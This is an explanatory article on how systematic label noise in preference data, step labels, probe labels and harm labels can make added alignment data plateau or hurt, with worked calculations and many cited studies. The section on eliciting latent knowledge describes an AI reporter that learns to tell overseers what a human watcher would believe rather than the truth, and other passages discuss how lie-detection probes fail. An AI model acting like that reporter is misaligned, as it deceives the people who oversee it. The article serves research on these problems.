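# When More Alignment Data Hurts: Systematic Label Noise in Reward Models, Preference Training, Probes and Safety Classifiers

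## What is systematic label noise, and what does it mean for more data to hurt?

In machine learning, label noise means wrong labels in a data set, such as a photograph of a dog labeled "cat" or a harmful request labeled harmless. The noise is systematic when the errors depend on features of the examples, so that they recur in the same direction as the data set grows. Collecting more data, the usual response to noise, does not cancel out systematic errors, and a model that sees enough of them can learn the pattern they follow.

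This matters for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, because much of that work depends on labels. A large language model first learns to predict unlabelled text. Its developers then shape and monitor its behaviour using smaller sets of examples that a person or another model has labelled.

### Four kinds of labelled data

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

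Step labels mark each step in a chain of reasoning, mostly in mathematics, as correct or incorrect. A process reward model learns from them to judge new reasoning step by step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) records only where the first wrong step occurs, since it is unclear what "correct" means for steps that build on an error. Human experts are expensive, so many teams estimate the labels automatically. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a model complete each solution eight times from a given step, and counted the step as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right final answer. This method can label a wrong step as correct, because a model can still reach the right answer from it.

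A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an output. Its training labels describe the text, for example as honest or as a lie. Researchers often assign these labels based on how they constructed the example. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), an honest and a deceptive training example can contain the same sentence about blue whales and differ only in the instruction before it, which says to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one.

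Harm labels mark a prompt or a response as harmful or acceptable. Developers use them to train safety classifiers, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. For example, the Qwen team used more than 1.19 million examples for the classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), and had several of its own language models vote on labels for the examples that had none.

### The Bradley-Terry model

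Reward models and DPO usually rest on the same formula. Suppose every response has a hidden quality score r. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) kept the formula and the pairs but replaced the score r with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). This term measures how much more likely response y to prompt x is under the model in training (π) than under a frozen reference copy (π_ref), scaled by a constant β. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) still describes this objective as the foundation of modern preference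 methods.

Under the formula, careful annotators will disagree without making a mistake when two answers are nearly equally good. Calling a label wrong therefore requires a reference judgment, such as that of an expert panel, a majority of annotators or a stronger model. The noise rate is the share of labels that differ from that judgment, and estimates vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a single automatic error-finder on five public data sets and estimated noise rates from 1.44% to 47.77%.

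### Random flips, instance-dependent noise and systematic noise

For example, a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest and gets two responses. One gives about 70 °C in a single line and adds that the figure varies with the weather. The other gives 85 °C and supports it with three confident paragraphs on altitude and air pressure. The short answer is right, but an annotator marks the long one as chosen. The effect of adding another thousand labels depends on why the annotator made this mistake.

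The annotator may have clicked the wrong button. If that happens on one pair in twenty, regardless of what the pair contains, the errors are random flips. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) calls this symmetric noise. These errors favour short right answers as often as long wrong ones, so they contain no pattern for a reward model to learn.

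Annotators may also mislabel a pair because the question is hard. Few people know the boiling point at that altitude, so they will err more often here than on a pair where one response is gibberish. Noise whose rate varies with the example is called instance-dependent. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) add this kind of noise to the Bradley-Terry model. If p is the true probability that A wins, the probability that A is marked as chosen is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where the flip rate ε can differ from pair to pair. They estimate ε partly from response length, on the grounds that long texts tire the reader.

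But difficulty alone need not favour either response. An annotator who guesses will pick the short one half the time. The noise becomes systematic when annotators consistently pick the long answer because it is long and sounds confident. The flipped labels are then concentrated in pairs whose worse response is longer and more confident, and are rare in pairs whose better response has those qualities. A reward model that fits such labels will reward length and confidence.

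Crowdworkers do behave somewhat like this. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to respond in an assertive or a hesitant tone and asked crowdworkers to mark the factual errors. For comparison, the researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves, though they admit they are not strictly unbiased. Judged against these annotations, the crowdworkers missed factual errors in general and missed more of them in assertive responses. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings, but that could be partly because good answers tend to sound assured.

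The evidence on length is more indirect. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to study how annotators read, and found that they tend to skip the later part of a response. They skipped more in the responses they went on to reject, so this does not show that they prefer long wrong answers, but they may miss mistakes late in a response. Replacing them with an AI judge may not solve the problem, since Pan and colleagues say such judges often favour verbose but factually incorrect outputs. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also warns that a model may consistently misclassify certain topics or do worse on particular styles of language.

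The overall noise rate doesn't show whether errors are systematic. Suppose annotators err on 5% of ordinary pairs and on 60% of pairs like the Everest one, which make up a tenth of the data. The overall rate is 10.5%. If every pair instead had a 10.5% chance of a flipped label, the rate would be the same, but most labels would be right for every kind of pair. In the first dataset, most labels on the Everest-like pairs are wrong, and collecting more of them won't change that. Theorists often exclude the worst cases by assumption. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires that, for every example, the probabilities of the two possible mistakes (a true positive labelled negative, a true negative labelled positive) sum to less than one. An annotator who chose by length alone would break that condition, because the label would carry no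 information about which answer is better.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) directly tested how the structure of label errors affects training. The researchers flipped the same number of correct labels in several ways, including at random and on the longest prompts. Models trained with random flips often kept improving throughout training, while those trained with flips on the longest prompts soon began to reproduce the errors. These artificial errors are cruder than anything real annotators would produce, but the outcomes differed even though the noise rate was the same.

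### Heterogeneous data

Pooled data can mislead a model even if every label is right. Suppose one team of annotators is told to reward accuracy and another to reward thorough explanation. The teams may well disagree about the Everest pair, though each label will be correct by its team's standard. Data pooled under one label are heterogeneous when they come from different sources or follow different standards.

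*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the annotation but never reaches the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. The annotator's goal can be hidden in the same way. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) considers data that combine preferences for helpful responses with preferences for harmless ones. If a request is dangerous, an annotator judging helpfulness may choose the full answer, while one judging harmlessness may choose the refusal. Annotators who share a goal may still disagree, because even those with the same values can interpret "helpful" or "harmless" differently, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out.

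Harm labels depend heavily on the standard used to assign them. The Qwen team added a third label, "controversial", for cases on which safety policies differ, and scored its classifier twice, counting those cases first as unsafe (strict) and then as safe (loose). The scores are F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number out of 100. On a benchmark called Aegis, the largest version of the classifier scored 91.4 under the strict reading and 76.0 under the loose one. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark the order reversed, with 68.8 under strict and 81.3 under loose. The classifier's judgements were the same under both readings, so the reversal comes from how strictly each benchmark defines "unsafe".

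Sometimes labels describe different objects. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of 6,000 prompts are labeled malicious, but only 1,535 of 41,944 prompt-response pairs are labeled harmful, because models mostly respond safely to malicious prompts. Merging the two kinds of label under "harmful" would create many contradictions, even though every individual label might be correct.

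Careful rechecking can correct a noisy label, but heterogeneous data may contain no errors, so training has to account for which standard each label reflects. The two are not always easy to distinguish. An annotator's preference for confident prose is legitimate, for example, unless the instructions asked for accuracy.

### Three senses of "hurts"

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the number of training examples. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) defines the curve as an average over many random draws of training examples, since any single draw may be unlucky. People who report that more data "hurt" may mean any of three things about this curve.

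The mildest result is a plateau, where added data bring no measurable gain. In a quality gap, training on a larger, noisier set gives worse performance than training on a smaller, cleaner one. Only a decline, where performance falls as data are added to the same set, is "more data hurts" in the strict sense.

Zhang and colleagues' process reward model trained on 860,000 automatically labelled samples scored an average F1 of 40.1 at locating the first wrong step. A model trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5. This is a clear gap in quality, but it does not show that adding more automatic labels did harm. The 860,000 samples gave a better result than an older automatic set about half the size.

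To establish a decline, researchers need nested training sets, where each larger set contains all of the smaller one, so that only the added data differs. They also need to tune equally for each set, because a learning rate and training length chosen for the small set may make the large one do worse for reasons unrelated to its labels. To establish a plateau, they need the same design, plus enough repeated draws and test items to detect a gain if there is one. For a quality gap, the sets need not be nested, but the starting model, tuning effort and test must match. Ideally the examples match too and only the labels differ, as when Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge relabel their 860,000 samples.

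When a probe's score drops slightly as training data is added, it is hard to tell whether more data hurt. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) measured probes' AUROC at seven training-set sizes, mostly with eight draws at each. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). For one set of probes, trained on examples generated by a Llama model, the mean AUROC rose from 0.708 at 10 examples to 0.867 at 170, then fell to 0.842 at 590. The fall might be a real decline or a plateau with some scatter, and the means alone are not enough to tell which.

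A real decline also doesn't prove that label noise caused it. Loog and Viering describe "peaking", in which error rises for a while, typically when the number of examples is close to the model's capacity, and then falls again, and "dipping", in which performance worsens and never recovers. Dipping requires a type of model that cannot represent the right answer and a training objective that differs from the measure of success, and it can occur with correct labels. To attribute a decline to systematic noise, one would want a second curve from the same examples with clean labels, and preferably a third with labels flipped at random at the same rate.

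### Why the test set needs trusted labels

Each of these comparisons needs a test set with trusted labels, meaning labels that someone has checked carefully enough to treat as correct. If the annotators who labelled the training data also label the test set, a reward model that favours the long wrong answer about Everest will be marked correct on similar test pairs. More data will then make the model match the annotators more closely, so the learning curve can rise while the model gets worse at telling good answers from bad.

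A medical imaging example shows the size of the effect. *False Confidence* (2026) compared one model's outlines of neck vertebrae in 76 images with two sets of labels, using an overlap measure on which 1 is perfect. The outlines scored 0.897 against expert labels and 0.973 against labels from a second model, which was trained partly on the same expert data and prone to the same mistakes. Human annotators can also leave patterns in the data that a model learns. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that accuracy on one question-answering data set fell by up to 23 points when the test examples came from annotators who had not contributed to the training data.

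Such errors can also change which model looks best. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found 1,428 mislabelled images in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, for which human checkers agreed on a correction. On those images, a large model called NASNet ranked first of 34 against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The reversal is partly arithmetic, because a prediction that matches an image's original label cannot match its corrected one. But this also means that NASNet led on these images by reproducing labelling errors. Over the full test set the rankings hardly changed, because only about 3% of the images were mislabelled.

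Accurate test labels are not enough if the test lacks the cases that matter. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes two probes trained on examples where the true answer was always the answer the task called for. Both were perfect on new examples of that kind. On examples where the two answers differed, one scored an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many existing lie-detection probes follow features that merely accompany truth in their training data, such as compliance with instructions, and built test sets that separate truth from those features. The labels in these experiments were correct, but the same precaution applies to noisy labels. A trusted test for the Everest error must include plenty of pairs in which the longer, more confident response is worse.

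## Why does adding data not average a systematic error away?

Random label flips largely cancel out because they fall on both sides of a comparison. Errors that all point the same way don't cancel, so more data only makes the biased estimate more precise. The same bias can flatten a learning curve, bend it downwards or do no harm, depending on how common the bias is, what data the developers already had and what the model can learn.

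### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose careful annotators would choose response A over response B with probability P, and every label has the same flip rate ε. The formula from Xu and colleagues for the recorded probability that A wins then simplifies to

ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

With P = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this gives 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead in score is the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), so the lead falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still leads, and every pair keeps its order as long as ε is below one half, because the factor (1 − 2ε) is then positive.

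Flips shrink large leads more than small ones. At ε = 0.2 no recorded probability can exceed 0.8, so no lead can exceed 1.39, however much better A is. As a result, the flipped labels no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If A leads B by 2.2 and B leads C by 2.2, A should lead C by 4.4, but the flipped labels give leads of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, and no three scores can produce those leads. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) recounts earlier results showing that maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit the scores, recovers the true ones when the data follow the model. Flipped data don't quite follow it, though they still contain the right order for every pair.

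Random flips mainly increase the number of labels developers need. Detecting a small lead takes about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of ε = 0.2 as it would without flips, and about 25 times as many at ε = 0.4 (the factor is 1/(1 − 2ε)²). *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the reward lost by trusting an estimated reward model instead of the true one. The bound falls faster with data when the best response's win rate is further from one half. Random flips pull win rates towards one half, so they slow learning. However, the proof assumes that the better response wins at least half of its comparisons.

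Experiments confirm that networks can tolerate a lot of random noise. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. At that extreme, only about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10.1 if all had been random, yet the best network classified 91% of the test images correctly. Networks needed more clean labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels per clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

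Rolnick and colleagues also tested structured noise, in which the wrong labels were more likely to be particular digits, such as those a network most easily confuses with the right one. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label became almost as common as the right label. This is a serious counterexample to the idea that patterned noise must do damage. But the wrong labels depended only on which digit an image showed, and there was no recognisable group of images, such as sevens with a crossbar, whose labels were mostly wrong.

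*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators to label up to 300,000 pairs. Much smaller reward models were trained on these labels and used to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt. In one version, each label was drawn at random with odds set by the large model's scores, as in Bradley-Terry, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The large model's scores for the chosen responses still rose with the number of pairs, roughly in line with the square root of that number's logarithm. The fit was a little looser than without noise, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that the noise needs more samples to average out.

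The proof that random errors average out relies on ranking responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. As comparisons accumulate, that share settles near its expected value, which is higher for better responses under the Bradley-Terry model. With systematic errors the shares still settle, but a worse response can have the higher expected share. For example, if labelers favor length, a short correct answer may settle below a long wrong one.

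### Where the order reverses

If ε exceeds one half on some recognisable kind of pair, the factor (1 − 2ε) turns negative and the order reverses for those pairs. With P = 0.9 and ε = 0.7, the recorded probability is 0.34, and a lead of 2.20 becomes a deficit of 0.66. A handful of labels might still favour the right answer by luck, but a sample of thousands almost certainly won't.

In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) let the flip rate vary from example to example but keep it below one half everywhere. They show that the best possible classifier for the noisy labels is then also the best for the clean ones. An imperfect classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error on noisy labels, where ρ is the highest flip rate. That factor is 5 when ρ is 0.4 and 50 when it is 0.49, so the guarantee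 becomes weak well before it fails at one half. The guarantee also assumes a model flexible enough to represent the best classifier.

The guarantee covers only decisions made at a cut-off of one half. Suppose a developer wants to block every request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If annotators flip 20% of the labels on such requests, the right cut-off on the noisy labels is 26%. This cut-off changes with the flip rate, so the developer would have to know that rate for each kind of request.

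Rankings can also go wrong even when every flip rate is below one half. For example, one request might be 90% likely to be harmful, with a flip rate of 30%, and another 80% likely to be harmful, with a flip rate of 5%. The noisy labels mark the first as harmful 66% of the time and the second 77% of the time, which reverses their order. Menon and colleagues prove that AUROC, which measures ranking, is safe under a stricter condition, roughly that errors are most common on truly ambiguous examples and become rarer as examples get clearer. A bias towards length may not meet this condition, because it can cause errors even when one answer is clearly better.

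### Adding biased data to clean data

A simple calculation shows how biased data can first help and then hurt. Suppose a team wants to estimate how helpful people find a chatbot's answer. It has 100 unbiased ratings from experts, and single ratings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. The team then adds m ratings from crowdworkers, which scatter just as much but run 0.2 too high on average because the answer is long. If the team takes the plain average of everything, the mean squared error is

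1/(100 + m) + (0.2m/(100 + m))².

The first term is random error, which shrinks as ratings accumulate. The second is the squared bias, which grows as the crowdworkers' ratings make up more of the average.

| Crowdworker ratings added | Random error | Squared bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.0003 | 0.0094 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0150 |
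| 900 | 0.0010 | 0.0324 | 0.0334 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |

The first few crowdworker ratings reduce the error, which is lowest at about 14 of them. From 34 onwards, the team would have done better with the expert ratings alone. With 900, it has ten times as much data as the experts alone provided, and more than three times the error.

Whether adding crowdworker ratings makes the error worse depends on the error a team starts with. A team with only 10 expert ratings starts with an error of 0.10, and every crowdworker rating it adds lowers that error toward a limit of 0.04. The same crowdworkers can harm a team whose error starts below 0.04.

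It also depends on the mix changing. If a tenth of the ratings are biased at every size of the data set, the bias of the average stays at 0.02 while the random error shrinks. The total error falls towards 0.0004 and stops there, which is a plateau. Plain averaging produces a decline only when the later data are worse than the earlier data, as may happen when a team starts with experts and scales up with cheaper labels. (Giving the crowdworkers less weight would limit the harm, if the team knew how biased they were.)

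### Learning the exception

A model that learns rules can get worse with more data even when the mix of preference pairs stays the same. Suppose 80% of the pairs are ordinary, and annotators label these correctly nine times in ten. The other 20% are tempting pairs, in which the worse answer looks better, as in the Everest example, and annotators label these correctly only three times in ten.

A model trained on little data may learn only the general rule, "prefer the better answer". It then picks the better answer in every pair but agrees with only 78% of the labels (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). A model trained on more data can also learn that the labels usually favor the worse answer on tempting pairs. It then picks the better answer in only 80% of pairs but agrees with 86% of the labels (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7).

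| | Truly correct | Agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the general rule only | 100% | 78% |
| Also learns the exception | 80% | 86% |

A developer who tests on labels from the same annotators will see measured accuracy rise by eight points while true accuracy falls by twenty, and may well decide to buy more labels.

The amount of data needed to learn the exception depends on how strongly training favours simple rules. Suppose a model adopts an extra rule only if it explains at least 20 more labels. The exception explains 40 more labels per hundred tempting pairs, or 8 per hundred pairs overall, so the model will adopt it after about 250 pairs. Real networks have no such explicit threshold, though Xu and colleagues rely on the finding that networks tend to learn general patterns before they fit noisy examples. If the same 22% of wrong labels were random flips, the correct rule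 without exceptions would remain the best fit, however large the dataset.

The example assumes that the model starts with the right rule. A model that initially preferred long answers might improve for a while with more data, because most of the labels are right.

The experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* come close to a real example of this. Researchers fine-tuned large models on labels from smaller models. The large models agreed with their labellers more often than the labellers were right, so they were copying some of the mistakes. In some cases, accuracy against the correct labels peaked and then fell within a single pass through the data. The researchers also measured how much of the performance gap between the small labeller and a large model trained on correct labels this training closed. On language tasks, stopping at the peak would have raised that share by 15 percentage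 points, but finding the peak required correct labels.

Encouragingly, larger students in the same experiments copied fewer of their labellers' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers suspect that one model's errors are hard for another model to learn, at least with limited data. They also warn that human errors may be easier to copy, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say. A preference for long answers, for example, is very easy to copy.

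### A decline that more data can repair

More data can also hurt when label noise is random, because large networks can memorise wrong labels. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. If the training set is much smaller than this, many different solutions fit it, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with little effect on its other predictions. If the set is much larger, the model cannot fit all the wrong labels. If the set is close to this size, the model can only just fit every example, and it distorts its other predictions to do so. Adding data can therefore raise error as the set approaches this size, then lower it again as the set grows further. Loog and Viering call this temporary rise peaking, and it is also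 known as sample-wise double descent.

In one of their experiments, some German-to-English translation models did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. In another, some image classifiers did no better with four times as much data. Random label noise made these effects stronger, often turning a plateau into a peak, but some peaks appeared without added noise.

*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) analyzes the simplest case, a linear model with 1,000 weights. The noise in the data averages zero, so the data is not biased. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and true weights of total length 1, the paper's formulas give an excess error of about 0.19 at 900 examples and 1.00 at 990. The error peaks at 1,000 examples, then falls to 0.10 at 1,100 and 0.01 at 2,000. At the peak, exactly one set of weights fits the data, and those weights must take extreme values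 to reproduce the noise.

In this case the error approaches zero as data accumulate, whereas in the ratings example it approaches 0.04. A developer who sees a decline could therefore try adding much more data, but a cheaper check is to average the predictions of several separately trained models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging helps a lot near the peak, where the models make different errors. It won't help if every model has learned to prefer long answers.

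Stopping training early is another check. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw more data hurt when they stopped training at the best point, though they know of no reason why it couldn't. Well-tuned regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, can also reduce the peak, according to *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020). When labels are flipped at random, a noisy validation set is good enough to find the stopping point, because error on noisy labels rises and falls with error on clean ones. When the label errors are systematic, the same method can give the wrong stopping point. In the weak-to-strong experiments on language tasks, stopping by the correct labels closed 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping by the small model's labels.

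Whether an error acts as random or systematic also depends on the model. Nakkiran and colleagues imagine labels flipped by a fixed rule that is too complicated for the model to learn. They expect these labels to produce the same double descent as random flips. A subtle factual confusion among annotators might likewise act as noise for a small reward model, while a larger model, or the same one with more data, could learn it as a pattern.

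### A biased judge or a different goal?

Developers cannot identify the bias from the labels alone. Suppose annotators choose the short, correct answer in 34% of Everest-like pairs. They may value accuracy but usually be fooled (P = 0.9, ε = 0.7). They may usually prefer the long answer and label accordingly (P = 0.34, ε = 0). Or they may prefer the short answer about two times in three but always record the opposite (P = 0.66, ε = 1). All three explanations predict the same 34%, so collecting more labels would make that estimate more precise without helping developers tell which explanation is right.

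Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour with the right planner, so even knowing how the person would act in every situation does not determine the reward function.

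Scientists often break ties by choosing the simplest explanation, but here that does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Among the simplest are some absurd ones, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or a perfectly rational person whose only wish is to do exactly what they do. And for every sensible explanation there is one of similar simplicity in which the person wants the exact opposite and consistently fails to get it. (The argument depends on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are complex is mostly informal.)

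Solving this problem requires what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. They point out that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. In practice, annotation guidelines and expert panels supply such assumptions. A statistical model can too, as when Xu and colleagues assume that flips can be predicted from features such as response length. But the choice of assumption determines which explanation the data seem to support.

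Pooling annotators with different goals creates a similar problem, though richer data can help with it. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison comes out even, just as it would if everyone chose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences in such a group, and that rankings of at least three answers are needed. In this example, rankings would reveal the two camps, but not whether either was mistaken.

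The problem may get worse when a model knows more than the people who label its answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. People train a part of it, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could learn to state what the AI has worked out, or to predict what a person watching the cameras would say. Both strategies fit the training labels equally well if the labelers are always right, but predicting the person fits better if they ever make a mistake, because it reproduces the mistake. As in the tempting-pairs example, each additional label with the same mistake increases this advantage.

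Christiano and colleagues fear that training could produce the wrong kind of reporter even from perfect labels, so they don't regard label errors as the main obstacle. They also see promising ways to cope with errors, such as penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, training another AI to point out how the labellers might be mistaken, and using training methods that need fewer examples. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, they estimate that the training could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Even the cleanest preference data set that Pan and colleagues examined had an estimated noise rate more than a hundred times higher, though not all of those errors will be systematic.

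Some experimental results suggest that a model trained on faulty labels can still represent the right answer internally. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, researchers fine-tuned a large model on a small model's labels, then used correct labels to fit a linear probe to the large model's activations. The probe was right 78% of the time on average, compared with 72% for a probe on the original model and 82% for a model fine-tuned entirely on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the faulty labels had made the right distinction easier to read from the activations, but the researchers still needed correct labels to find it.

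## How often are preference labels wrong, and in what patterns?

Published noise rates for preference labels vary widely, and much of that variation comes from which person's or program's judgment each study treats as correct. Some of what researchers count as noise is legitimate disagreement. An overall noise rate also doesn't show whether the errors are systematic.

### Measured noise rates

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gathers noise rates from earlier studies and puts the usual range at 20–40%. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, it reports rates of 19–37% for crowdworkers and 15–34% for AI judges. For AI judges, it also reports 22% on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries, and 27.9–30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between chatbot responses.

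Gao and colleagues call a preference noisy if it disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice, but their table doesn't show what the preferences behind each figure were checked against. This makes the figures hard to compare. For example, if a study tests an AI judge against crowdworkers' labels, every crowdworker mistake that the AI avoids counts as a mistake by the AI.

Pan and colleagues estimated label errors with a program called Cleanlab, without human review. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, or 38.97%. Cleanlab normally uses a classifier that learns from part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest. It flags an example when the classifier confidently predicts a label other than the recorded one. "Confidently" here means, roughly, at least as sure as the classifier is on average about examples that carry that other label. The 38.97% is therefore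 the share of labels suspected to be wrong, and some of them may be correct.

The figure for HH-RLHF may be too high. The data set has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples, so Cleanlab probably judged each response on its own, whereas the annotators compared two. A mediocre response that beat a terrible one is labeled "chosen", which a classifier can flag as an error when it evaluates the mediocre response alone. The three data sets with low estimates (HelpSteer at 3.58%, UltraFeedback at 6.09% and PKU-SafeRLHF at 1.44%) all include ratings of individual responses, which suit this kind of check better. Differences in data format may explain as much of the gap as differences in the annotators' care.

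Systematic errors can make such an estimate too low. If most long wrong answers carry the label "chosen", the classifier learns to predict that label for them and tends not to flag it. In the earlier example, annotators labelled only three in ten tempting pairs correctly. A classifier that had learned this pattern would tend to flag the three correct labels and pass the seven wrong ones.

### One data set, four referees

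The measured error rate in HH-RLHF depends on what the labels are checked against. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels and then counted the labels that the model contradicted. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 crowdworkers compare pairs from the same data set, and they agreed with the original labels 56.1% of the time. Wu also cites the data set's creators, who reported 63% agreement between their own researchers and their annotators.

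| Referee | Share of HH-RLHF labels contradicted |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the same labels (*RLTHF*) | 25% |
| The creators' own researchers (cited by Wu) | 37% |
| Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | 39% |
| New crowdworkers (Wu) | 44% |

The samples differ somewhat, since Wu's crowdworkers saw pairs from a selection of 300, but that is unlikely to explain the whole range. Random guessing would contradict 50% of the labels, so the new crowdworkers reproduced them only a little better than chance. The reward model contradicted the smallest share of labels, probably because it was trained on those same labels and learned their patterns.

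Researchers who check labels also make mistakes, which can inflate the measured error rate. Suppose the annotators and the researchers each mislabel a quarter of the pairs, independently. They disagree when exactly one side is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of pairs. The researchers' 37% could therefore mean that about a quarter of the labels are wrong, or that 37% are wrong and the researchers made no mistakes. Mistakes that both sides share lower the measured rate, because the two sides agree on those pairs.

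### Disagreement that is not a mistake

Wu cites a 2025 study, *Diverging Preferences*, as finding that annotators disagree on over 30% of examples because of systematic factors. These disagreements aren't necessarily mistakes, because differences in taste or values can be just as systematic.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in judgments of harm by asking 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Raters disagreed more about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range, such as a question about what academic literature reports on self-harm. People with more experience of toxic behaviour online tended to give higher ratings, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones.

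Li and colleagues argue that developers should model this disagreement instead of averaging it away, but the effects they measured are modest. The raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits, against 27% for features of the prompts. They point out that most of the variation comes from the prompts by design, which limits what traits could explain. Even so, much of the remaining variation could come from mistakes, passing moods and values that the survey didn't measure.

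Sometimes the people who prepare the data decide which values the labels favour. *Helpful or Safe?* examines UltraFeedback, a preference data set labelled by GPT-4. The original labels score responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. A widely used version reduces these scores to one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. When helpfulness conflicts with safety, that single label has to favour one of them.

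### Raters who contradict themselves

Asking the same person twice can help separate noise from differing values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found 44 cases in the PRISM data set where someone scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers classed 25 of these as "non-attitudes", answers from people who had no real opinion. One person, for example, gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of these, someone gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and later 54. The answer could look balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. The classification is the researchers' interpretation, but in most of these cases a reward model would have no stable preference to learn.

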